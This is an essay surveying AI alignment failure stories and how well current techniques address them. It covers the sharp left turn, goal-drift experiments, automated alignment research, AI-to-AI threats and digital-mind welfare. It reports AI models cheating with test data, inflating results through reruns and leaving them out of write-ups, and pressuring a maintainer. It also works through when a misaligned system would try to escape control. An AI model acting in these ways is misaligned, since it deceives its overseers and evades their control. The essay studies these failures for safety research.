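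The argument depends on a difference between abilities and goals. Many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons work everywhere. Soares compares this to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But a system can use accurate thinking to pursue almost any goal, and nothing similar draws its goals towards the ones its developers want. Growing ability may even undo earlier training, since a capable system has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goals are.

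Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it did this through hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes.

Soares also imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in video games. The systems follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn and can apply its skills in the real world, where it does not accept being shut down.

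If Soares is right, good test results before the turn give little reassurance about safety after it, which also makes the prediction hard to test. Soares admits that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence is already available. A technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, as might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but Soares doesn't specify the thresholds.

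### Three plans and their authors' replies

In a follow-up, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares reviewed other people's research. Soares counted at least nine approaches that assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. About three that MIRI supported were attacking part of it, and one or two others might help if they succeeded far beyond expectations. Soares wrote most of the review as imaginary conversations and warned that it probably misrepresented some of the plans, so the researchers' replies are important.

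One plan, Truthful AI, was to train AI systems to tell the truth, so that developers could ask a system whether it was plotting against them. Soares saw no reason for truthfulness to survive the sharp left turn better than anything else developers train into a system. Nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and truth is much harder to define than diamond. A co-author replied that Truthful AI "was not trying to solve the hard bit of alignment", which puts the sharp left turn outside its scope. The co-author said the plan might instead leave society better prepared and produce some knowledge that would help with alignment later.

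A second plan, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), was to train a "reporter" to reveal what another AI system knows. Soares objected that after the turn the system might gain new abilities through its own thinking, so developers could not easily correct it with more training. Its concepts might also change so much that the reporter could no longer interpret them.

Paul Christiano, who works on ELK, replied that researchers were already considering such cases, including systems that might search for plans internally or work out better ways to think. He thought some of these cases posed real problems but none ruled out the approach, partly because a system that was still aligned would try to stay aligned as it changed. He mainly objected that Soares had not described a particular way of thinking that would defeat the reporter. Another researcher answered that describing the problem precisely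 might be the hardest part of solving it.

Christiano seems right that a vague danger is a poor guide to research. But in 2022 the ELK researchers were still looking for a reporter that could keep up with ordinary training, so they could hardly claim to have one that would still work after the turn.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman made the most direct claim to address the problem. Armstrong argued that a simple goal may work well until a system develops a more detailed picture of the world, in which the goal could mean several things. Their approach, concept extrapolation, is meant to make the system update its goal whenever its picture of the world changes.

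Their first test used pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled examples, the word always matched the expression, so the labels could refer to either. The algorithm then saw unlabelled pictures, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, and had to recognise that the labels had two possible meanings. Soares thought it was worth having AI ask people about ambiguous cases, but didn't see how this would make a far more capable system pursue the meaning they chose. Gorman said that some of their methods might generalise, and called this "a hopeful statement".

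### Three versions of the story

The sharp left turn combines three dangers. A system's abilities could jump while its goals stayed the same. This would be disastrous if the goals had always been slightly wrong but the system had been too weak for it to matter. Its goals could also shift without a jump in ability, as it learned, reflected or built a successor. Or it could propose plans too complex for anyone to check, so that people would have to trust it or give up the benefits.

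| Version | Nearest technique | Grade of claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden jump in ability | Research on natural abstractions | Partial | Much more capable systems use concepts that people can recognise |
| Goals that shift after training | Concept extrapolation | Partial | A method tried on image labels also works for the goals of powerful agents |
| Plans too complex to check | Safeguarded AI | Targeted | People can describe the world, and what counts as safe, accurately enough |

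Natural abstractions, a research programme led by John Wentworth, starts from the idea that the structure of the world determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds should arrive at many of the same ones. Researchers who understood these concepts might be able to find them inside an unfamiliar AI and choose which ones it should pursue. Soares doubts that the programme will succeed, but agrees that success would solve a large part of the problem. It would not solve all of it, because finding a concept inside a system does not by itself make the system pursue it.

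Other defences might work if a system's goals change after training. Arb Research lists work on keeping goals stable while a system modifies itself. Thornley's shutdown proposal might let people switch off a system whose goals had changed, but not a successor it built without the same neutrality about shutdown.

Safeguarded AI most clearly claims to address this problem, because David Dalrymple proposed it for plans that nobody can check. People check a description of the world instead of the plan, so the difficulty moves to writing that description. A proof that a new medicine is safe would be worth little if the description left out an organ that the medicine damages. Debate might also help people judge complex plans, but its most detailed safety argument covers only systems that are slightly superhuman and whose individual mistakes do little damage.

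### Goal drift in today's models

Researchers can already measure a mild form of changing goals. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) introduced a simulation in which an AI agent invests money over a long period while other messages push it away from its assigned goal. All the agents they tested drifted to some degree. As the record of their earlier behaviour grew, the agents seemed to become more likely to copy patterns in it.

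Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The main instruction was to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged the agent to reduce emissions. No stock served both goals. They calculated drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / total budget

where A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal and B is the money in stocks that serve the other one. An agent with all its money in the right stocks scores 0. With three-quarters in the right stocks and a quarter in the wrong ones it scores 0.25, and with everything in the wrong stocks it scores 1.

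Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted by more than a trivial amount. But when newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably went back to maximising profit. In a harder test, the agents had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini again went first. Most of the models that took over recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old environmental stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

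This is only weak evidence for the failure story, because the models are no longer the latest and the drift came from the text they were reading, not from a lasting change in what they had learned. Still, inherited drift could be a problem when one AI agent hands a long project to another, because the second may treat the first agent's record as a guide.

The experiments also show why drift differs from misalignment. In another simulation, agents in an emergency room had to treat insured patients first, so an agent that treated the sickest first counted as drifting. An agent that never drifts may still be unsafe. Menon and colleagues warn that agents with firmer goals may be better at sustained deception and harder to correct.

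### Whether developers could fix techniques as they fail

The main reply to these worries is that AI improves gradually. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, a technique should fail in small ways first, and developers can repair it before the failures become catastrophic. Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on this kind of gradual progress.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that humanity leapt ahead because culture began to preserve what individuals learned, and that AI development lacks a comparable cause. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genome once. Pope estimates that if people passed on just one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would advance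 about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers don't discard learning on anything like this scale, so they couldn't make a comparable gain by starting to preserve it.

Pope accepts that progress could still become very fast if AI did AI research or gathered its own training data. But developers could experiment with both in advance, and Pope expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working. Pope compared eight of these techniques with eleven recent advances in capability and expected no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. For example, a new model design might require different settings for training on human feedback, but ordinary engineering could deal with that.

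Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy, but still expects a dangerous transition. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes argues that open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains because they could do all three. In January 2025, Byrnes thought public AI models could not yet do this to any significant degree without people. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, where software can check proofs, but there is no similar way to check a business strategy or a moral argument.

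An AI that could judge its own ideas in any field would keep finding options nobody had considered during its training. It would then have to apply its goals in situations unlike any its developers had tested. This could happen without a larger model or a new training run, so a smooth trend in computing power would not rule it out.

Byrnes also presents the opposite argument, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Knowing what you want is often easier than knowing how to get it. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that learned such preferences could apply them to technologies that don't exist yet. Byrnes questions whether the AI would really be motivated by those preferences, and whether the motivation would survive as its ideas changed.

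Recent measurements show rapid progress but no obvious break. The research organisation METR tracks AI "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks.

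Doubling every seven months means growing slightly more than threefold per year, while doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold. Even if the curve stays smooth, developers may have little time to notice that a technique is failing, find out why and replace it. Experts also find this pace hard to predict. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that forecasts made in January for the whole year already seemed much too conservative a month later, at least for software engineering.

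The measure has limits, however. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. A model that completes a task half the time is also far from reliable.

Smooth average progress can hide a threshold. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong:

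| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

Each row cuts the error rate by the same factor, yet the ability to complete the plan seems to appear from nowhere.

Behaviour can change more abruptly than ability. Imagine a misaligned system that gets 1 unit of what it wants by cooperating, 10 units by escaping human control, and nothing if it tries to escape and fails. It does better by cooperating until its chance of succeeding passes 10 percent. If that chance rose from 9 to 11 percent, a test of its abilities could easily miss the increase, but the system would switch from cooperating to trying to escape. METR's results are therefore some evidence against a sudden jump in ability, but much weaker evidence against a sudden change in behaviour.

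### Having AI do the alignment research

Google DeepMind and others hope for bootstrapping, in which AI systems help align their more capable successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls this a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. Bootstrapping would cover all three versions of the story indirectly, since nobody would need to solve them today if AI could solve them in time. But it is a strategy for finding alignment techniques, not a technique itself, so it doesn't close a gap.

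In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith says, roughly, that a developer must never build AI more capable than it knows how to make safe. AI can speed up both capability and safety research, so automating research helps only if safety keeps pace with capability.

Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sets out what success would require. Developers would have to evaluate alignment research even when they could not test it by experiment or check it formally. They would have to stop AI systems from scheming to undermine the research, or get good work from them despite the scheming. They would also need enough time, data, computing power and staff. Carlsmith thinks developers could plausibly fail at any of these, but that people can do a lot to improve the odds.

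There is some evidence that AI can do part of the alignment work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best method worked better than ideas from experienced researchers, preserved the model's other abilities, and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The researchers excluded about 2.4 percent of the 1,601 runs because the agents had cheated, for example by secretly using test data.

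This is an impressive result on problems that researchers can score. It is weaker evidence about the problems in this story, which nobody can reliably test for, and a model 4.5 times larger is still a long way from one far beyond human ability. The researchers caution that the result covers only these ten failures, not alignment in general.

Critics doubt that the success will extend to harder problems. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI researchers could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if none of them meant to deceive anyone. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters have used that assumption to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

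Byrnes accepts that AI tools might make human researchers about 50 percent more productive, but thinks that a tenfold increase, or replacing the researchers altogether, would require AI that can judge and build on its own ideas without human help. The alignment of such AI is in doubt, so relying on it to solve alignment would be a "chicken-and-egg error". Carlsmith's target is AI that matches the best human experts, which is well short of superintelligence. The strategy depends on these systems being safe enough to trust with alignment research before anyone has solved alignment.

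## Honest error, conflict between AI systems and mistreated digital minds

Suppose an AI system designs a microbe to break down plastic waste, and neither the system nor its reviewers realise that the microbe will also kill crops. An honest error like this becomes catastrophic if people act on it on a large scale and nobody notices until it is too late to undo the damage.

### Whether safety engineering is enough

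Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering, such as checking a system's work. Checking works best when mistakes are random, because a second attempt is then unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out how random the mistakes of AI models are. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

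Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have a mean squared error of 4, but averaging many answers would reduce the error only for the second model.

Hägele and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even when comparing different attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest. They predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents,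 but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

If the researchers are right, honest error deserves more attention relative to deceptive takeover, and repeated checks would catch many mistakes. But an irreversible action, such as releasing a microbe, can't be repeated so that the results can be averaged. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers trained very capable models on badly specified goals. Inconsistent errors aren't necessarily honest either, since a model that schemed in one attempt out of ten would also look inconsistent.

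The closest technique in Arb Research's list is building agents that ask for help when mistakes are irreversible. This is at most a partial claim to prevent the failure, because an agent must detect that an action is risky before it asks, and the system that designed the microbe detected no risk.

### Safety research that looks right

Ordinary engineering has more trouble catching honest mistakes when an AI is judging whether another AI is safe. Bowkis and colleagues see this danger in bootstrapping, where one badly wrong assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system, even if none of the agents that produced the assessment intended harm.

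Some of this research has a clear test of success, such as whether a theorem has been proved. But researchers can't safely test a powerful system by giving it a real opportunity to betray them, so they study substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models. Deciding what those results imply takes judgement, and human judgement on such questions may be consistently wrong. Agents that learn from human approval would then learn the same errors.

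Evidence can also mislead even when every study is sound. Suppose the chance of a new model scheming starts at 50 percent, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If all ten rely on the same untested assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance close to 33 percent.

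Human scientists make such mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Training favours work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the model under test can see.

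AI-written research can already look better than it is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a training method, with 3,000 hours of processor time per model. Epoch compared the results with a recent method, unknown to either model, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of that method's gain, after adjustments for slower training and for improvements that didn't count. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

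The write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both gave detailed descriptions of methods that had little effect, and both barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

This was not clearly an honest error. Both models recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. For a developer who relies on the research, it matters more whether reviewers can catch the problem than why it happened. Epoch's reviewers could, because they had a clear measure of success and a human result for comparison.

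Experts who already know a problem well can also catch errors. In the two case studies behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. No such experts will exist for a system more capable than any before it.

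Alignment research by AI has had more success, with some caveats. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Human researchers had recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do, and the Claude agents recovered 97 percent. Their best method also recovered 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on programming, but it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The 97 percent result alone would have suggested a much larger improvement, though this was an early trial of a single idea.

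Later results held up better. In the August study of ten alignment failures, Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on alignment tests, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. The company did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training, and acknowledges that the tests are only stand-ins for real behaviour.

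Debate is claimed to prevent some failures of this kind. In the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, it should make an agent's answers to research questions correct, which would prevent honest errors as well as sabotage. But Bowkis and colleagues, who include debate's co-inventor Geoffrey Irving, think existing versions of debate have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain findings that share assumptions. They suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could then check properly.

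The best reason to doubt the story is that people might notice a wrong assessment before it caused a disaster. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. If progress is gradual, a misjudged model may also misbehave in minor ways first, unless it is capable enough to hide its faults.

### Threats that AI systems carry out

Conflict between AI systems could cause a catastrophe even if each system faithfully served its owner. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two systems bargaining over a resource. Each can make a commitment that outsiders can verify, for example by handing the negotiation to a successor with fixed instructions. Each locks its successor into demanding 60 percent of the resource before it can see that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120 percent, and neither successor can back down. If both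 systems have also committed to punish a refusal, they carry out their threats.

A system could instead promise to withdraw its demand if the other side had made an incompatible one. But a rival that knew about this promise could exploit it by demanding more.

DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies how advanced AI could cause astronomical amounts of suffering. Threats are one way this could happen, because they work best when they target what the victim cares about most. If an AI's owners want to prevent suffering, a rival might threaten to create it, perhaps by running vast numbers of digital minds in misery. AI coercion has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent published an attack on a software maintainer to pressure him.

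Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, are meant to make such threats harmless. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the idea with a business dispute. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market, and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business if he refuses. Bob therefore gives his AI agent an extra goal: it should care as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Suppose the possible outcomes have these values in dollars:

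| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent gives in | +150 | −150 |
| Bob's agent refuses, and Alice runs the advertisements | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's agent refuses, and Alice burns $100 | −100 | 0 |

If the agent gives in half the time, Alice earns $25 on average from either threat, but Bob loses $225 on average if she threatens to run the advertisements and only $75 if she threatens to burn the money. Bob could give Alice a reason to switch to burning by making the agent care slightly more about it, so that a threat to burn $99 would be just as persuasive as a threat to run $100 of advertisements.

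A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The parties don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be. Another kind is a fallback agreement. Suppose one AI demands half the say over the values of a future system, while another demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep their demands but agree in advance that, if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device, which is still dangerous but much less destructive.

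DiGiovanni calls safe Pareto improvements "an unusually robust approach to preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems". That is a targeted claim, and a developer could train a surrogate goal into a system, so this story is not a gap by the definition used here. But the claim depends on several conditions, including that the other party believes the agent really has the surrogate goal. The parties must also not demand more because conflict would do less harm, as people with insurance sometimes take greater risks.

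An ordinary safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval could also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had already killed everyone who could approve. Surrogate goals would probably also do little against an AI that wanted its opponent to suffer, because burning money would not satisfy it. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a separate research programme on spiteful and sadistic traits in models.

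Oesterheld and colleagues were the first to test surrogate goals in language models, using 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a directory listing. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

Instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning it on suitable responses worked much better, as did having a model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and then respond to the translation without seeing the original. The researchers also checked whether models would try to stop money from burning when nobody had made a threat, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burned banknotes. The translation method changed behaviour in such cases by at most about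 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9.

These tests used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. The models could only give in or refuse, and they responded to written scenarios rather than to an opponent who could choose which threat to make. The experiments therefore show that a model can treat the two threats alike, but not that an opponent would believe this and make the harmless threat instead.

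Nobody appears to have published a test of surrogate goals in a current model. DiGiovanni's impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements. A 2026 guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes planned tests of whether models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements, but the work is at an early stage.

The story is open to doubt because it needs AI systems sophisticated enough to make unbreakable commitments but careless enough to make disastrous ones. DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AI would probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort by researchers, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on when the stakes are so high.

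### Minds that nobody meant to hurt

Digital minds could also suffer in ordinary commercial use. A company might unknowingly build a system that can suffer, then run millions of copies because copying is cheap. Their training or work might distress them, and the people able to change this would have little reason to investigate. By the time the evidence was convincing, many businesses could depend on the systems and resist reform, as the meat industry has often resisted better conditions for farm animals.

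Aligning an AI system with its developers' intentions would not prevent its mistreatment, because the developers intend it to do useful work and may have no intentions about how it feels. A perfectly obedient system might be easier to mistreat, since it would not refuse or try to leave.

Alignment training could also hide the problem. Human raters tend to prefer a cheerful assistant, so a model may learn to sound content whether or not it is. Developers could also train it to deny having feelings, regardless of whether it has any. In either case, asking the model how it feels would reveal little. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the company wants to avoid Claude masking its internal states, including negative ones.

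Some people argue that a fully aligned AI would enjoy helping and would not suffer at work. Alignment might prevent much of the harm if training shapes what a system feels as well as what it does. But if training shapes only behaviour, a suffering system and a contented one could give identical answers, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell them apart.

Anthropic has taken some precautions. During a welfare assessment before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the model consistently avoided harmful tasks and showed apparent distress when users persisted with them. In August 2025, the company let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer apps when users remained abusive after repeated attempts to redirect them. In November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring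 them.

These measures target the story directly, though Anthropic presents them as precautions that take few resources and says it is deeply uncertain whether its models' welfare matters morally. They are not alignment techniques, because they don't make a system do what its developers intend, so the story remains one that no alignment technique claims to prevent. The measures also cover only a small part of it. A user whose conversation Claude ends can start another immediately, and leaving an abusive chat would not help a model that suffered during training or routine office work.

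The main doubt is whether AI systems can suffer at all. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about pain, so they could describe it convincingly without feeling any. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued in August 2025 that studying AI welfare was premature and could encourage people to believe that chatbots are conscious. That is a real drawback, but ignoring the question would also do harm if some future systems do suffer. A company with strong evidence that a profitable model was suffering would have to decide whether to stop selling it. The precautions taken so far have required too little sacrifice to show what any company would do.

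## Testing whether a gap comes from neglect

A failure story may lack a good defence because hardly anybody has tried to build one. If so, we would expect few people to be working on the problem and employers to have little reason to pay for more work on it. We would also expect experts who consider the story to call it important, and the first people who try to build a defence to make quick progress, because the easy ideas are still untested. Quick progress is the strongest sign of neglect, since a problem that nobody knows how to solve can also worry experts and have few people working on it.

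For most of the eight candidate gaps, at least one alignment technique turned out to claim to prevent the failure, at least in part. The test is still useful for those stories, because neglect can explain why a defence is weak as well as why none exists.

### Counting papers

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and July 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a similar method on ten conferences, including three on AI ethics, and found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290.

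| Main topic | Three conferences, 2019 to July 2026 | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Gradual disempowerment | No category | No category |
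| Seizure of power with AI | No category | No category |

Neglect could explain the low conference counts for multi-agent safety and AI welfare. But counts are also low for scheming, control and biological risk, which belong to deceptive takeover and misuse by outsiders, and those stories have some of the clearest targeted claims. Companies do much of this work and often describe it on their own websites. They also have good reason to keep some of it secret, because details of a safeguard can help people get around it. Other ideas, such as the sharp left turn, first appear in online essays. A low count therefore shows only that a topic is rare at conferences.

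The categories also limit what counting papers can show. A paper on gradual disempowerment would probably be placed under policy and governance, or outside safety. Silva and Oduro classify research on unaccountable decisions and unfairly shared burdens as ethics, a separate category of 4,226 papers. Only 58 of those are mainly about labour and data work, and 27 about surveillance and policing, so adding them would not change the results much. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* also found that AI's effects on working conditions are discussed much more in the ethics literature than in the safety literature.

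Two counts can give different results even when their categories have the same names. Interpretability papers outnumber multi-agent papers by about 15 to 1 in the first count and 40 to 1 in the second. The counts cover different years and conferences, but they also use different rules for sorting papers, and Silva and Oduro call their definitions their main design decision.

Silva and Oduro wanted to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. They argue that whether researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it rather than on how severe it is. Their data cannot establish why researchers classify harms this way, but the warning applies to any list of catastrophes, including the eleven stories compared here.

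A keyword search doesn't rely on fixed categories. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 for threats to people's thinking and mental health, and found 10 relevant papers. None concerned deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI. Deskilling could contribute to gradual disempowerment. However, the search would have missed any paper that described the problem in other words.

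### Counting people

According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on related work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Organisations listed under interpretability had about 120 of the technical staff. Two groups working on multi-agent alignment had 11 between them, and one organisation studying lock-in had 2. The analysis had no category for gradual disempowerment or digital minds.

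These figures are rough. Each organisation has a single category, so all 40 people listed for Anthropic count towards interpretability, and any multi-agent specialists at Google DeepMind are counted in a miscellaneous group. Commenters pointed out that the list omits academics who work on safety outside safety organisations and overcounts some institutes with broader interests.

The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours has estimated, in three articles, how many people work on different AI problems. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number at around 1,000 for AI alignment and control, and "in the tens" for many other AI risks. *Extreme power concentration* gives "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" for power seized or concentrated through AI, with fewer working on it full time. *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* gave a similar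 figure for that subject in early 2024, which may well be out of date. These estimates are informal, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of about twenty to account for the difference.

### What companies have reason to study

AI companies' choices of safety research have looked lopsided for some time. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, and none was mainly about multi-agent safety. The zero for multi-agent safety was misleading even then, because DeepMind had a team on game theory and multi-agent systems, and the search missed some relevant papers whose titles lacked the right keywords or whose first authors worked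 elsewhere.

Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company could gain from each kind of research: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, or a more useful product. Human feedback makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful, so companies have good reason to fund research on it. They have less to gain from research on multi-agent safety. When agents from several companies cause harm together, it may be unclear who is at fault, so no single company's reputation is at stake and regulators struggle to write rules. Competition law might also make it difficult for rivals to test their agents together. Companies want agents that work well with others, but this gives them a reason to study cooperation rather than harm to outsiders.

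Sometimes a company has a reason not to investigate a risk. Delaney and colleagues point out that if a company deliberately builds a deceptive model to study deception, it may produce evidence that leads to new regulation or helps prove negligence in court. The same reasoning seems to apply to evidence that a profitable model can suffer.

The incentives are probably worst for gradual disempowerment, because an AI that can replace staff is what many customers want to buy. Strauss, Moure and colleagues argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that companies have commercial reasons not to study or publicise harm from products already in use. They found that only 4 percent of papers from five leading companies dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. But the figure for six leading American universities was only 6 percent, so company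 incentives can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the reason may be that outsiders can rarely see companies' records of how people use their systems. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics also follow the industry's lead, and that working on problems that already have tests leads to publications sooner. They admit that this explanation rests heavily on their own perception.

### Asking experts

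If a problem is neglected, experts should think it deserves more attention than it gets. Three recent surveys are relevant, though each asked a different group a different question.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research. The 53 who took part rated how important each area was and how much progress an extra $10 million over two years would bring. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a score out of 25. Research on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly, which supports the idea that the subject was neglected.

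The detailed rankings deserve less trust. The top area, how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 (5.00 for importance × 4.25 for prospects), but only three people rated its importance and four its prospects. Respondents mostly rated areas they knew well, which probably raised the importance scores, since people rarely spend years on a subject they consider unimportant. The survey also counted harm as severe if it exceeded 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, which is a low threshold for a report on catastrophes. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and research on AI's social setting, so the results contain almost nothing about gradual disempowerment or coups.

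A second survey did ask about seizures of power. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leaders in existential risk work, asked attendees how their community should shift its resources. Of the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, 43 wanted more effort on human takeovers that use AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. When asked separately to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, while advocacy, policy and governance came near the top.

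Together, these answers suggest that many respondents consider the danger neglected but expect the missing defences to be political. The evidence is weak because the second question was not specifically about takeovers.

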